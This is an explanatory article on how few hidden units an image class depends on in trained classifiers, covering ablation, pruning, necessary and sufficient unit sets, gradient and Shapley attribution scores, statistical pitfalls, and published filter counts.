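# How Few Hidden Units an Image Class Depends On, and How Far Networks Can Be Pruned

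## What would it mean for a class to depend on a few hidden units?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "bedroom" or "ski resort". Most of the early experiments used convolutional neural networks, which are stacks of layers, each computing a new set of numbers from the numbers in the layer below. Training adjusts millions of weights until the network's labels agree with those people gave to a large collection of pictures. Nobody decides in advance which part of the network will be used to recognise which class. A trained network may need a handful or thousands of its parts to recognise ski resorts. The direct way to find out is to disable parts and count the resulting errors.

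### From a picture to a score

A picture enters the network as three grids of brightness values, one each for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer holds a set of filters, which are small blocks of weights. It slides each filter over the grids, multiplies the weights at every position by the values beneath them and adds up the products. A further step usually sets negative sums to zero. Each filter produces a new grid, called a feature map or channel, with high values wherever the picture contains the filter's pattern. In a fully connected layer, each neuron takes a weighted sum of all the values from the layer below and outputs a single number.

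A hidden unit is one neuron of a fully connected layer or one whole channel of a convolutional layer. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) used "unit" for both in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, and *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) starts from the same two cases. A single weight is much smaller than a unit. For example, a convolutional filter, which computes one channel, has 4,608 weights if it reads 512 channels through a three-by-three window. A unit's activation is its output for a given picture.

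The last step turns activations into one score per class, the logit. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, described the simplest arrangement. The network averages each channel of its last convolutional layer over the picture, which gives one number F per unit, and the score of a class is a weighted sum of these numbers. Most networks also add a constant for each class, the bias. A function called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. If a class has weights w and bias b, and its strongest rival has weights v and bias d, the lead of the class over the rival is

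lead = (w₁ − v₁)F₁ + (w₂ − v₂)F₂ + … + (b − d).

For a given image, each unit in the last hidden layer raises or lowers the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring rival class by a definite amount, and the network labels the image correctly when that lead is above zero. Units in earlier layers have no such definite contribution, because later layers transform their outputs.

### Ablation, pruning and fine-tuning

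Ablation means fixing a unit's output at a constant, usually zero, and running the network otherwise unchanged. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, repeat the objection that a layer may never have received zero in training. But Morcos and colleagues found that fixing a unit at its average activation, the obvious alternative, did more damage than fixing it at zero.

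Pruning permanently removes parts of a network to make it smaller and faster. Unstructured pruning deletes individual weights, leaving the layers the same size but missing some connections. Structured pruning deletes whole units. In *Pruning Filters for Efficient ConvNets*, Li, Kadav and colleagues (2016) removed whole filters. Removing a filter also removes its output channel and every weight in the next layer that applied to that channel. They then trained the remaining weights further, a step known as fine-tuning. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, they cut the computation in VGG-16, a 16-layer network, by 34%. Its error was 6.75% before pruning and 6.60% after fine-tuning.

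Fine-tuning a network after an ablation shows what the surviving weights can take over. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) disabled up to 80% of the filters in one layer of a related network, VGG-19, and a single round of further training recovered most of the lost accuracy. This recovery is poor evidence about what the network relied on before the ablation, and an ablation without retraining is a better test of that.

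The number of hidden units a class depends on matters for interpretability because a person can examine twenty units but hardly thousands. It also matters for compression because it limits how many units an engineer can delete before the network can no longer recognise some class. Other ways to shrink a network include quantisation, which stores each number with fewer bits, and distillation, which trains a small network to match the outputs of a large one. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) compares these methods.

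### How an average hides a lost class

Overall accuracy is the share of all test images that the network labels correctly, and class accuracy is the same share within one class. If every class has the same number of test images, overall accuracy is the average of the class accuracies. If a network with 365 classes went from recognising every image of one class to recognising none, that would lower overall accuracy by 1/365, or 0.27 percentage points. With 1,000 classes, it would lower it by 0.1 points.

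In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) trained AlexNet, a 2012 network design, to recognize 365 kinds of place, then ablated one unit that responds to beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Summed over all 365 classes, the overall drop of 0.2 points is about 73 points, net of small gains elsewhere, and these two classes account for 38 of them.

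The masking is much weaker when there are few classes. Meyes and colleagues also ablated single units in a tiny network that classifies the ten handwritten digits, and removing one that served mainly the digit 1 lowered overall accuracy by 11.6 points.

Comparisons between classes have to account for differences in image counts and starting accuracy. Test sets often contain more images of some classes than of others, which gives the common classes more weight in overall accuracy. For this reason, *Synthetic Image Oversampling for Rare-Class Representation Learning in Deep Facial Phenotyping* (2026), which deals with rare disorders, reports the average over classes alongside the average over images. Classes also differ in accuracy before any units are removed. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) lists 91.4% for automobiles and 62.5% for cats in one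 conventionally trained model on CIFAR-10, so a drop has to be measured from the class's own starting accuracy.

Some experiments use a third measure, balanced single-class accuracy, which treats the network as a detector for one class. It averages the percentage of pictures of the class that the network accepts and the percentage of all other pictures that it rejects. Chance is 50%. A network that never answers "ski resort" also scores 50%, because it rejects every other scene but misses every ski resort. A score near 50% can therefore mean that the network no longer recognizes the class at all.

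Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, used this measure on a VGG-16 network that classifies scenes into 365 categories. Of the 512 units in its last convolutional layer, they ablated the 20 that mattered most for ski resorts, without retraining. Balanced accuracy on ski resorts fell from 81.4% to 53.5%, while overall accuracy fell from 53.3% to 52.6%. If false alarms were rare both before and after ablation, the network went from recognising about 63 in 100 ski resort images to about 7.

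### Necessary sets and sufficient sets

The claim that a class "depends on" some units can mean two things, as an invented example shows. Suppose that six hidden units feed the output layer, and that for one photograph of a ski resort they add 4.0, 2.0, 1.0, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to the lead of "ski resort" over its strongest rival class. These contributions total 8 and the bias is −3, so the lead with all six units is 5. Assume also that the strongest rival stays the same whichever units are removed.

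With the strongest unit off, the lead is 1 and the label is still correct. With the two strongest off, the lead is −1 and the label is wrong. With only the strongest unit on, the lead is 1 and the label is correct.

A necessary set is a set of units whose removal destroys recognition of the class. The two strongest units here form a necessary set. A sufficient set is one that preserves recognition when the other units in the layer are removed. The strongest unit is sufficient by itself, but it is not necessary, because the five weaker units also add up to 4.0 and are enough for recognition without it.

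If the bias is −6 instead, the full lead is 2, but the lead is −2 both without the strongest unit and with that unit alone. The unit is now necessary but no longer sufficient. *Bigram Subnetworks* (Chang and Bergen, 2025) draws the same distinction for language models. A component that duplicates work done elsewhere is sufficient but not necessary, while one that alone performs one step of the work is necessary but not sufficient. An experiment must therefore remove the units to establish that they are necessary, and keep only those units to establish that they are sufficient.

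Bau and colleagues ran both tests on the ski resort class. Ablating the 20 units brought the network close to chance, while ablating the other 492 left balanced accuracy at 77.7%, a loss of 3.7 points. The 20 units are thus necessary for recognizing ski resorts, and they are sufficient if that loss is acceptable and every other layer stays intact. They are not sufficient for the full task, since accuracy over all 365 classes fell to 2.1% when only those 20 were kept. *ApproxBrain* (2026), which works on networks wired like real nervous systems, found alternative sufficient sets that passed only under a looser tolerance, and found that changing the task changed which neurons the network required. A sufficient set is therefore well defined only for a stated task and tolerance.

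There can be more than one set of either kind. In the example with a bias of −3, removing the units worth 4.0, 1.0 and 0.2 also produces an error, with a lead of −0.2, and keeping only those worth 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5 gives a correct label, with a lead of 0.5. The whole layer is trivially both necessary and sufficient, so researchers want to know the size of the smallest set. The two searches are connected because removing units prevents recognition only if it takes at least one unit out of every sufficient set. Hadad and colleagues prove a formal version of this link and use it to find small circuits, their word for sufficient subnetworks.

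They also show why testing one unit at a time can mislead. Their toy network combines its components by exclusive-or, so two identical signals cancel. Suppose three components remain, one carrying the right answer and two carrying the same irrelevant signal. Removing either duplicate spoils the output, because nothing cancels the other, but removing both leaves the output correct. A search that tries only single removals would stop at three components because each seems indispensable, even though one is enough.

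### Concentration and redundancy

Concentration is the degree to which a class's accuracy depends on a small share of the units. The example is fairly concentrated because one unit is enough to keep the label correct and removing two can make it wrong. If the same total of 8 were split equally among six units, at 1.33 each, it would take three units to keep the label correct, and four would have to be removed to make it wrong. With all their units intact, both networks would give the same answer with the same lead of 5, so only ablation would distinguish them.

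Redundancy is different from concentration, and a class can have both. A class is redundant when several units, or groups of units, carry information that can replace one another, as the strongest unit and the other five can. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, took a random 20% of the 2,048 units in the last hidden layer of ResNet50, a 50-layer network, and trained a new output layer on them to sort CIFAR-10 pictures. Accuracy came within 5% of that achieved with the full layer. This is consistent with the ski resort result, because a new output layer can use any information in the remaining units, while the original output layer has fixed weights and may use few of them.

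Ablation results can also easily suggest redundancy that isn't there. In the digit network of Meyes and colleagues, removing two units together did more harm than the two single removals added up, which they took as a sign of redundant representations. In the six-unit example, removing either of the two strongest units alone causes no error and removing both causes one, although neither unit is a copy of the other. This happens whenever the class's lead is large enough to survive the loss of either unit but not both.

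### The retention curve

A retention curve plots accuracy against the number or share of units kept. For a single photograph, we can plot the lead instead of accuracy, using the same six numbers. The table shows the curve with the strongest units kept first, with the weakest kept first, and for six equal units.

| Units kept | Lead, strongest first | Lead, weakest first | Lead, six equal units |
|---|---|---|---|
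| 0 | −3.0 | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| 1 | 1.0 | −2.8 | −1.7 |
| 2 | 3.0 | −2.5 | −0.3 |
| 3 | 4.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 4.5 | −1.0 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 4.8 | 1.0 | 3.7 |
| 6 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

When the strongest units are added first, the curve climbs steeply and then flattens. The first unit adds 4.0 and the last adds 0.2, so half the units give a lead of 4 out of 5. Returns diminish because the units are unequal and ranked correctly. They would increase if the order were reversed, and if the units were equal, the curve would be a straight line in any order. How steeply a measured curve rises therefore depends partly on the importance score used to rank the units.

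In real networks, the contributions of different parts also may not simply add up. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) restored the parts of a particle-physics classifier one at a time, starting with the best. The fifth part raised the score for separating the two categories from 0.909 to 0.947, more than its rank would suggest, because it works only when the earlier parts have been restored.

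Each image in a test set has its own lead, and removing units lowers accuracy only when an image's lead drops below zero. In the example, removing five of the six units, weakest first, leaves the label correct, but with two classes the probability that softmax assigns to it falls from 99% to 73%. A measured accuracy curve can therefore stay flat over many removals while the leads shrink, then drop quickly once many of them fall below zero at about the same point.

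## How is a unit's influence on a class measured?

To draw a retention curve, researchers first rank the units by a score for each unit's influence on the class. The simplest score is how much removing the unit harms the network's performance on that class. Other scores estimate this harm from gradients or average it over many combinations of removed units. These methods can give very different estimates of the same unit's influence, especially when another unit can compensate for its removal.

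In the formulas below, N is the full set of units in a layer or network, and V(S) is the network's performance on one class when only the units in S are working. Performance can mean class accuracy, balanced single-class accuracy or the average margin between the class's score and the highest score among the other classes.

### Single-unit ablation and the replacement value

The single-ablation score of unit i is the performance lost without it:

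dᵢ = V(N) − V(N without i).

Measuring a layer of 512 units takes 513 runs through the test images, one with the intact network and one with each unit removed. Each run covers all classes, so together they give the drop for each unit on each class. To remove a unit, Zhou and colleagues set its weights and bias to zero. In *How Important Is a Neuron?*, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) set the bias to minus infinity. Because the network turns negative sums into zero, the unit then outputs zero for every image.

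A researcher can also fix the unit at its average activation over many images (mean ablation), or give it the activation it had for a different image (resampling). Morcos and colleagues found that mean ablation did more damage than setting units to zero in CIFAR-10 networks, where they computed a separate mean for every position in the feature map and removed units cumulatively. A likely reason is that zero is an ordinary output for such units, while mean ablation sends the later layers a faint, constant version of the unit's pattern for every image. In *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014) reported that only about 27% of the outputs in the fifth convolutional layer of a network similar to AlexNet were above zero.

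Zero and mean ablation have the same effect on units whose outputs are centred on zero. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, studied a vision transformer, a network that treats a picture as a sequence of patches. They ablated a random half of the neurons in its attention layers, which combine information from different patches. Accuracy on ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 object classes, fell from 80.3% to 48.7% with either zero or mean ablation, and to 39.3% when they substituted activations from pictures made of random pixels.

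They attribute the damage to two causes. The network loses the information that the unit carried, and its later layers receive a value that was rare in training. *Shannon observables* (2025) supports this separation by proving that replacing a unit's output with anything independent of the picture and its label always destroys the same amount of information about the label, namely the part that no other unit supplies. Zero, mean and resampled values all qualify, so if they produce different drops, the difference comes from how the fixed later layers respond to the substitute. A drop that appears with both zero and mean ablation is therefore better evidence than a drop that appears with only one.

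Later layers can also make a unit's influence look smaller or larger than it is. In language models, part of the behaviour often survives an ablation because later components change their output, which researchers call self-repair. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) traces this to components that were already counteracting the ablated one. After the ablation they counteract it less, by an amount that depends on how far the replacement value is from the original, so the measured drop understates what the component contributed. *Beyond receptive fields* (2026) describes how ablation can overstate a component's contribution in networks that label sequences. When a normalisation step pools statistics over the whole sequence, ablating a component also disturbs that shared step. In that case, ablating the component and retraining the network without it gave results that differed about tenfold.

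### Greedy removal

Measuring each unit's drop once and removing the 20 units with the largest drops assumes that the drops stay the same as units are removed. A greedy search avoids this assumption. It removes the unit whose loss hurts the class most, measures all the remaining units again in the damaged network, and repeats. Zhou and colleagues ran such a search separately for each scene class and compared it with removing units in random order. The ski resort experiment of Bau and colleagues used a single ranking by individual drops.

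Removing 15 of 256 units greedily takes 256 + 255 + … + 242 = 3,735 evaluations for each class. A single ranking takes only 257 evaluations, one for each unit and one for the intact network, and these cover all classes.

A greedy search can also choose badly at the first step. In the six-unit example from the previous section, with contributions of 4.0, 2.0, 1.0, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and a bias of −3, no single removal changes the label, so a search scored on whether the label is correct rates all six units equally. A search scored on the lead removes the strongest unit, then the second strongest, and finds the smallest necessary set in two steps. The lead is less useful when two units are true duplicates and the next layer uses whichever is larger, because removing either one leaves the lead unchanged. The search may then remove many minor units before it removes either duplicate. The size of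 the necessary set it finds is therefore only an upper bound on the size of the smallest one.

### Estimates from gradients

A gradient, here ∂C/∂aᵢ, is the rate at which the class score C changes when the activation aᵢ of unit i changes slightly. One forward and one backward pass through the network give the gradients of all units for a picture. The simplest estimate multiplies activation by gradient:

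aᵢ × ∂C/∂aᵢ.

Activation times gradient assumes that the local slope stays the same all the way down to zero activation. In the last hidden layer, with C as the lead over a fixed rival, this is true, and the result is exactly the contribution (wᵢ − vᵢ)Fᵢ from the formula for the lead. In earlier layers the slope can change along the way, and the estimate can be far off, as two examples adapted from Dhamdhere and colleagues show. Suppose a unit outputs 2 and the next layer caps it at 1. The slope at 2 is zero, so the estimate is zero, although the whole output of 1 came from this unit. If instead the next layer passes on only the amount above 1, and the unit outputs 1.1, the slope is 1 and the estimate is 1.1, but the unit has added only 0.1 to the result.

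Internal influence leaves out the activation and averages the gradient over a chosen set of images P, such as all pictures of one class:

influenceᵢ = average over P of ∂C/∂aᵢ.

Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, proposed internal influence partly because a unit can be highly active without affecting the prediction. When they kept only about 1% of a layer's units, chosen by average activation, the network recognised no image of the class in any case they tried. C can also be the difference between two class scores, such as those for sports car and convertible, in which case internal influence identifies the units that distinguish the two classes. A weakness of internal influence is that it measures the effect of a further change in a unit's activation, not the effect of its present activation. For example, a unit with output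 −1 and slope 1 lowers the score by 1, but its internal influence is +1.

Conductance, which Dhamdhere and colleagues introduced, follows the response along its whole course. It starts from a baseline picture x′, usually black, and fades in the actual picture x, with α running from 0 to 1. For each pixel p it multiplies the slope of the class score by the slope of the unit:

conductanceᵢ = Σₚ (xₚ − x′ₚ) ∫ (∂C/∂aᵢ)(∂aᵢ/∂xₚ) dα.

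The sum over pixels made this slow to compute. By the chain rule, as Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, pointed out, the sum of the pixel terms is simply the unit's own change in activation. A program can therefore take K steps from black to the full picture and add up

(∂C/∂aᵢ at step k) × (aᵢ at step k − aᵢ at step k−1).

In the capped example this gives 1, and in the threshold example it gives 0.1. The conductances of all units in a layer add up to C(x) − C(x′), the score difference between the picture and the baseline.

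The scores are guaranteed to sum to the change in output only when they cover the whole layer. In a network for handwritten digits, Shrikumar and colleagues took the 10% of units whose activations had moved furthest from baseline, reset them to baseline, and compared the change in output with the sum of their scores. In the second convolutional layer, the error for conductance was within 0.1% of the error for gradient times the change in activation. The error was 43% smaller for DeepLIFT, an older method that uses fixed rules to pass differences from the baseline back through the layers. DeepLIFT took 15 seconds, while conductance with ten steps took 564 seconds, though they note that better batching would speed up conductance.

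Dhamdhere and colleagues compared the estimates with the drop caused by ablating single units on 100 ImageNet pictures. The correlation was 0.92 for activation times gradient, 0.79 for conductance, 0.49 for internal influence and 0.07 for activation alone. They caution that this comparison favours activation times gradient, because removing one unit at a time is close to taking a gradient. To avoid that bias, they also used each measure to pick a few filters, trained a new classifier on those filters alone and averaged its accuracy over four sets of five classes. With five filters, accuracy was 68.9% for conductance and 56.9% for activation times gradient. With 20 filters, it was 87.8% and 84.4%. Conductance was better at finding informative units in this test, but these need not be the units the original network relied on.

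### Redundancy and the Shapley value

Single ablation can miss units that matter. If either of two units is enough to recognise a class, removing only one has no effect, so both score zero, even though the network can't recognise the class with both removed.

The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, credits each unit with its average effect over all the combinations of other units it might join. For n units,

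φᵢ = (1/n) Σ [V(S with i) − V(S)] / (number of sets of the same size as S),

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out unit i. The same number results from switching the units on one by one in a random order, noting how much performance rises when unit i arrives, and averaging over all orders. With two interchangeable units, whichever comes first raises performance from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of one half.

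Two units that are useless alone but sufficient together also get a Shapley value of one half each, because the whole gain is credited to whichever unit is added second. The Shapley value alone therefore cannot distinguish redundant units from units that are needed together. The table also shows performance with only one unit kept, on a scale where 0 is performance with neither unit and 1 is full performance.

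| How two units serve a class | Loss when one is removed | Performance with one alone | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Both are needed | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Each supplies half | ½ | ½ | ½ |

The same effect appears in the six-unit example if V is 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. All six single-ablation scores are zero, while the Shapley values are 0.68 for the strongest unit, 0.13 for each of the next two and 0.02 for each of the last three. The units worth 2.0 and 1.0 score the same because both are needed to replace the strongest. If V is the lead instead, the contributions add up, and both measures give each unit its exact contribution. The choice of performance measure can therefore matter as much as the choice of formula.

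A researcher can test all 64 combinations of kept and removed units in a group of six. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) did this for neurons tied to the word "an" before a vowel, measuring how far the model's output probabilities moved from the original. Removing any single neuron left this distance between 0.06 and 0.07, so the other neurons could compensate for its loss. In a different group, which copies text from the prompt, removing one specific neuron raised the distance from 0.05 to 7.37.

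A layer of 512 units has 2⁵¹² combinations, too many to test, so researchers sample them. In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) removed units in random orders and recorded the drop in performance after each removal. They stopped following an order once performance fell below a threshold, assuming that further removals would change little. They also stopped sampling a unit once its confidence interval was clearly inside or outside the top 100. On SqueezeNet, a compact network with 2,976 filters, this second shortcut reduced the samples needed from around 100,000 per filter to fewer than 10,000 for most filters.

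Ghorbani and Zou compared Shapley values with conductance on Inception-v3, a larger network, using accuracy on the class "carousel". Removing the top ten filters by conductance left accuracy at 64%, while removing the top ten by Shapley value left it at 20%. With 20 filters removed, the figures were 40% and 8%. The Shapley ranking therefore found filters whose removal did more damage. Two choices limit what these results can be compared with. *Neuron Shapley* uses "zeroing out" to mean fixing a filter at its mean output, so the drops are not directly comparable with those reported by Zhou or Bau and their colleagues, who set filters to zero. Ghorbani and Zou also excluded the 20% of filters that contributed most to overall accuracy before ranking filters for a class, so a filter vital to carousels and to most other classes could not appear in the list.

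### From unit scores to concentration

Once every unit has a score, one way to measure how few units account for a class is to count those needed to reach 50% or 90% of full performance. In the six-unit example, one unit supplies 50% of the total contribution of 8, and four units are needed to pass 90%.

In 2014, Agrawal and colleagues counted how many of the 256 filters in a network's last convolutional layer each of 20 object classes depends on. For each class, they trained a linear classifier on all the filter responses and ranked the filters by the size of their weights. They then trained a new classifier on the top filter, the top two, the top three and so on, through 17 set sizes. They measured performance by average precision, which is highest when every picture of the class ranks above every other picture. Because each set got a new classifier, the count may be lower than the number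 of filters the original network uses. The largest set sizes also jump from 50 to 80 to 100, so a reported 80 means anything from 51 to 80. Weight size is only a rough guide to a filter's influence, since a filter with small outputs needs a larger weight to have the same effect as one with large outputs.

Zhou and colleagues summarised each unit by its maximum class accuracy drop, the largest fall in accuracy that ablating it causes in any class. Sorting the units by this number gives a curve, and they read a flatter curve as a sign that single units carry less class-specific information. This measure does not show how many units a given class needs. Meyes and colleagues instead computed, for each class, the standard deviation of its accuracy drops across all 20 single-unit ablations in a layer. A high value means that the class is localised in a few units. But if a class depends on two duplicate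 units, every drop is near zero and so is the standard deviation, which makes the class look evenly spread.

A further measure condenses all the scores s into an effective number of units:

effective number = (sum of s)² / (sum of s²).

The effective number is n for n equal scores and 1 for a single non-zero score. The contributions in the example give 8² / 21.38, or about 3. The Shapley values for a correct label give about 2, so an effective number means little unless the author states which score it is based on. The formula also requires non-negative scores, because positive and negative scores cancel in the numerator. Small errors can inflate the effective number in large layers. If 20 of 512 units score 1 and the other 492 score 0.05 because of noise, the effective number is about 94 instead of 20.

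A cut-off removes such noise but can also limit how many channels count as important. *What is Missing?* (2026) counts a channel as important for a class if it holds at least 5% of the class's total attribution, after discarding negative values. If the total contains only positive values, at most 20 channels can pass, however many the network uses to represent the class.

These numbers don't show whether the units matter only for the class in question, but *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) tests this in vision transformers. It ablates between 1% and 99% of the channels most prominent in a pattern linked to the target class, then plots performance curves for that class and a randomly chosen other class. The difference between the areas under the two curves measures how specific the damage is to the target class. Each trial uses ten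 images per class, so a single trial is noisy.

### The largest of many drops

Picking the largest drop in accuracy among hundreds of classes tends to select chance variation. Suppose ablating a unit has no real effect on any particular class but disturbs the scores slightly, so that in every class, each image has a 5% chance of changing from right to wrong and a 5% chance of changing from wrong to right. The true drop is then zero in every class, but the largest measured drop will probably be above zero.

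With 200 images in a class, the losses and gains average ten each. Their difference has a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.10), or 4.5 images, which is 2.2 percentage points of class accuracy. Among 365 classes, the largest difference is on average 2.95 standard deviations above zero, so one class's accuracy appears to drop by about 6.6 points. With 1,000 classes of 50 images, the standard deviation is 4.5 points and the largest apparent drop is about 14.

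Zhou and colleagues used test sets of these sizes, with 200 images per class for scenes and 50 for ImageNet. Removing their bed-detecting unit lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 points, far outside the chance range for scenes. On ImageNet, a maximum drop of 10 points would be unremarkable at this rate of random changes. The largest drop expected by chance increases further when the search covers units as well as classes. Among 256 units and 365 scene classes, it would be close to 10 points if the changes were independent.

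To avoid mistaking luck for a real effect, researchers can choose classes or units on one set of images and measure the effect on another. For example, they can find the class whose accuracy drops most on half of the images, then report that class's drop on the other half. If the first drop was luck, the second will be zero on average. Units should also be ranked on separate images, because a top 20 chosen on the test images will include some units that ranked highly by chance. Bau and colleagues ranked units on the training images and measured the effect of removing them on held-out images, for all 365 classes. Ghorbani and Zou split the 50,000 ImageNet validation images into two halves, one for ranking and one for testing. Each half has about 25 images per class, so one image changes class accuracy by about four percentage points.

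Removing many units may hurt a network whichever ones they are, so testing on separate images does not show whether the ranking mattered. To check that, researchers remove random sets of the same size. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) used both checks. It ranked channels by their link to the tail in a single picture of a Birman cat and applied that ranking to every Birman picture in the test set. With 70% of the channels ablated, the probability of the correct class was 0.61 when the highest-ranked channels were removed first, 0.88 when the lowest-ranked were removed first, and 0.83 on average over 50 random orders. In *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025), ablating greedily chosen channels in VGG-16 cut a score for the quality of a common type of heat map to 39% of its original value, while ablating random sets of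 equal size left such scores at about 99.5%.

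## How many units does a class depend on in trained classifiers?

Researchers have reported that a class depends on anywhere from one filter to a hundred or more. Part of this range comes from differences between the classes. The rest comes from whether the experiments removed units or kept them, and from how they defined recognising a class.

### Filter counts for twenty kinds of object

The oldest of these counts is from 2014. Agrawal and colleagues took a network trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet and trained new classifiers on larger and larger sets of its filters. The 20 object classes came from PASCAL, a collection of photographs in which people have drawn boxes around everyday objects. The classifiers used each filter's highest response to the contents of a box. Agrawal and colleagues repeated the count with a copy of the network that they had fine-tuned on PASCAL. The table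 gives the smallest set they tried that reached 50% or 90% of full performance, which is the average precision with all 256 filters.

| Class | 50%, ImageNet training only | 50%, after fine-tuning | 90%, ImageNet training only | 90%, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | 1 | 15 | 10 |
| Cat | 2 | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| TV monitor | 2 | 2 | 25 | 20 |
| Car | 3 | 2 | 30 | 25 |
| Dog | 2 | 3 | 30 | 35 |
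| Bicycle | 3 | 1 | 35 | 30 |
| Bottle | 10 | 5 | 35 | 30 |
| Chair | 5 | 3 | 35 | 35 |
| Aeroplane | 15 | 10 | 40 | 35 |
| Bus | 10 | 5 | 40 | 35 |
| Motorbike | 3 | 10 | 40 | 40 |
| Horse | 10 | 15 | 45 | 30 |
| Potted plant | 10 | 5 | 45 | 35 |
| Train | 10 | 5 | 45 | 40 |
| Sheep | 20 | 15 | 50 | 40 |
| Bird | 15 | 20 | 80 | 80 |
| Boat | 15 | 15 | 80 | 80 |
| Dining table | 15 | 15 | 80 | 80 |
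| Cow | 15 | 10 | 100 | 50 |
| Sofa | 25 | 15 | 100 | 80 |

In the network trained only on ImageNet, the median class needed 10 filters to reach half of full performance and 40 to reach 90%, or 4% and 16% of the layer. Fine-tuning lowered the medians to 5 and 35. The count for 90% fell in 13 classes, stayed the same in six and rose for dogs. Some counts changed oddly; motorbikes, for example, needed three filters for half performance before fine-tuning and ten afterwards. The counts come from one network and its fine-tuned copy and have no error margins, so small differences between classes mean little.

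People may need only a single filter partly because they are by far the most common objects in PASCAL. A classifier that ranks the boxes at random has an average precision roughly equal to the share of boxes that show the class. Random ranking therefore gets a classifier for people part of the way to its 50%, while one for sofas starts close to zero.

Agrawal and colleagues looked for grandmother cells, a neuroscience term for cells that respond only to one complex thing, such as the face of one's grandmother. A perfect grandmother filter for cats would respond more strongly to every cat than to any other object. They found filters that came near this for bicycles, people, cars and cats. For most other classes, even with the best filters, a response threshold low enough to include a modest share of the right objects also included many wrong ones. They concluded that the layer's code is mostly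 distributed, meaning that several filters have to respond together to identify an object.

They also listed the 50 most useful filters for each class and reported little overlap between the lists, with more between related classes. Two random lists would share 19.5% of their filters on average. The 20 lists have 1,000 entries drawn from only 256 filters, so the average pair must share at least 15%. The reported overlap can therefore be only slightly below chance, and most of these filters serve several classes.

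### Removing one unit, then ten

The 2014 counts show how many filters are enough for a newly trained classifier. To find out which units the original network uses, researchers have to remove units without changing its weights.

The bed unit described earlier, whose removal lowered accuracy by 23 points on youth hostels and 15 on bedrooms, is one of 256 in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes. When Zhou and colleagues removed a unit that responds to waterfalls, accuracy on the waterfall class fell by 50 points, and accuracy on fountains and hot springs also fell. For more than half of the units in that layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on some class by over 10 points, although no single removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as one point. At the rate of random changes assumed in the previous section, the worst-hit of 365 scene classes would appear to lose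 about 6.6 points by chance. Chance may therefore contribute to the drops just above 10 points, but it can't explain a drop of 50.

Removing one unit sometimes harms several seemingly unrelated classes. In an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, removing a unit that responds to trade signs on a white background made the network worse at recognizing ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles, which have little in common apart from the lettering on them. Such a unit matters to several classes because it responds to something that appears in the pictures of each.

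Zhou and colleagues then ran their greedy search on the scene network, once for each class. Average class accuracy was 50.6% before any units were removed. Removing five units lowered a class's accuracy by about 28 points on average, to about 23%. Removing ten units, or 4% of the layer, lowered it by more than 40 points, to below 11%. Removing the same number of random units made a negligible difference.

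These averages are probably somewhat too high. Zhou and colleagues appear to have chosen the units using the same validation images they used to measure the damage, so each step of the search also picked up some losses that were due to chance. The random sets do not correct for this because they involve no selection.

### Units that most classes need

Removing even one unit can greatly reduce overall accuracy. The digit network of Meyes and colleagues has 20 units in its first hidden layer and an overall accuracy of 94.6%. Removing the most important of these units lowered overall accuracy by 44.5 points. Accuracy fell by more than 80 points on each of the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9, by about 30 on 6 and 8, and by less than 10 on the other four. Four other units in the same layer had little effect, and removing one of them lowered overall accuracy by 1.4 points.

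Ghorbani and Zou found something similar in Inception-v3, which has 17,216 filters before its output layer, so the result is probably not due to the size of the network. They ranked the filters by Shapley value for overall accuracy and disabled the highest-ranked ones by fixing each at its mean output. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 74% to 38% with ten filters disabled, to 8% with 20, and to no better than guessing with 30. Disabling 20 random filters did not change accuracy. When they ranked the filters by conductance instead, they had to disable about twice as many for the same drop in accuracy, so the count depends on the ranking method.

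The most important filters tended to lie in the early layers, where they respond to colours and simple textures that every later layer builds on. Zhou and colleagues ran their greedy search in the last convolutional layer, where units have had more opportunity to specialise. A statement such as "removing 20 units leaves overall accuracy intact" should therefore specify the layer and the rule used to select the units.

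Ghorbani and Zou's rankings for single classes leave out the 20% of filters that contribute most to overall accuracy. For each of the four classes reported (carousels, zebras, police vans and dumbbells), disabling the top 40 filters, or 0.2% of the network, sharply reduced accuracy on that class with little loss of overall accuracy. These class-specific filters were more common in the deeper layers.

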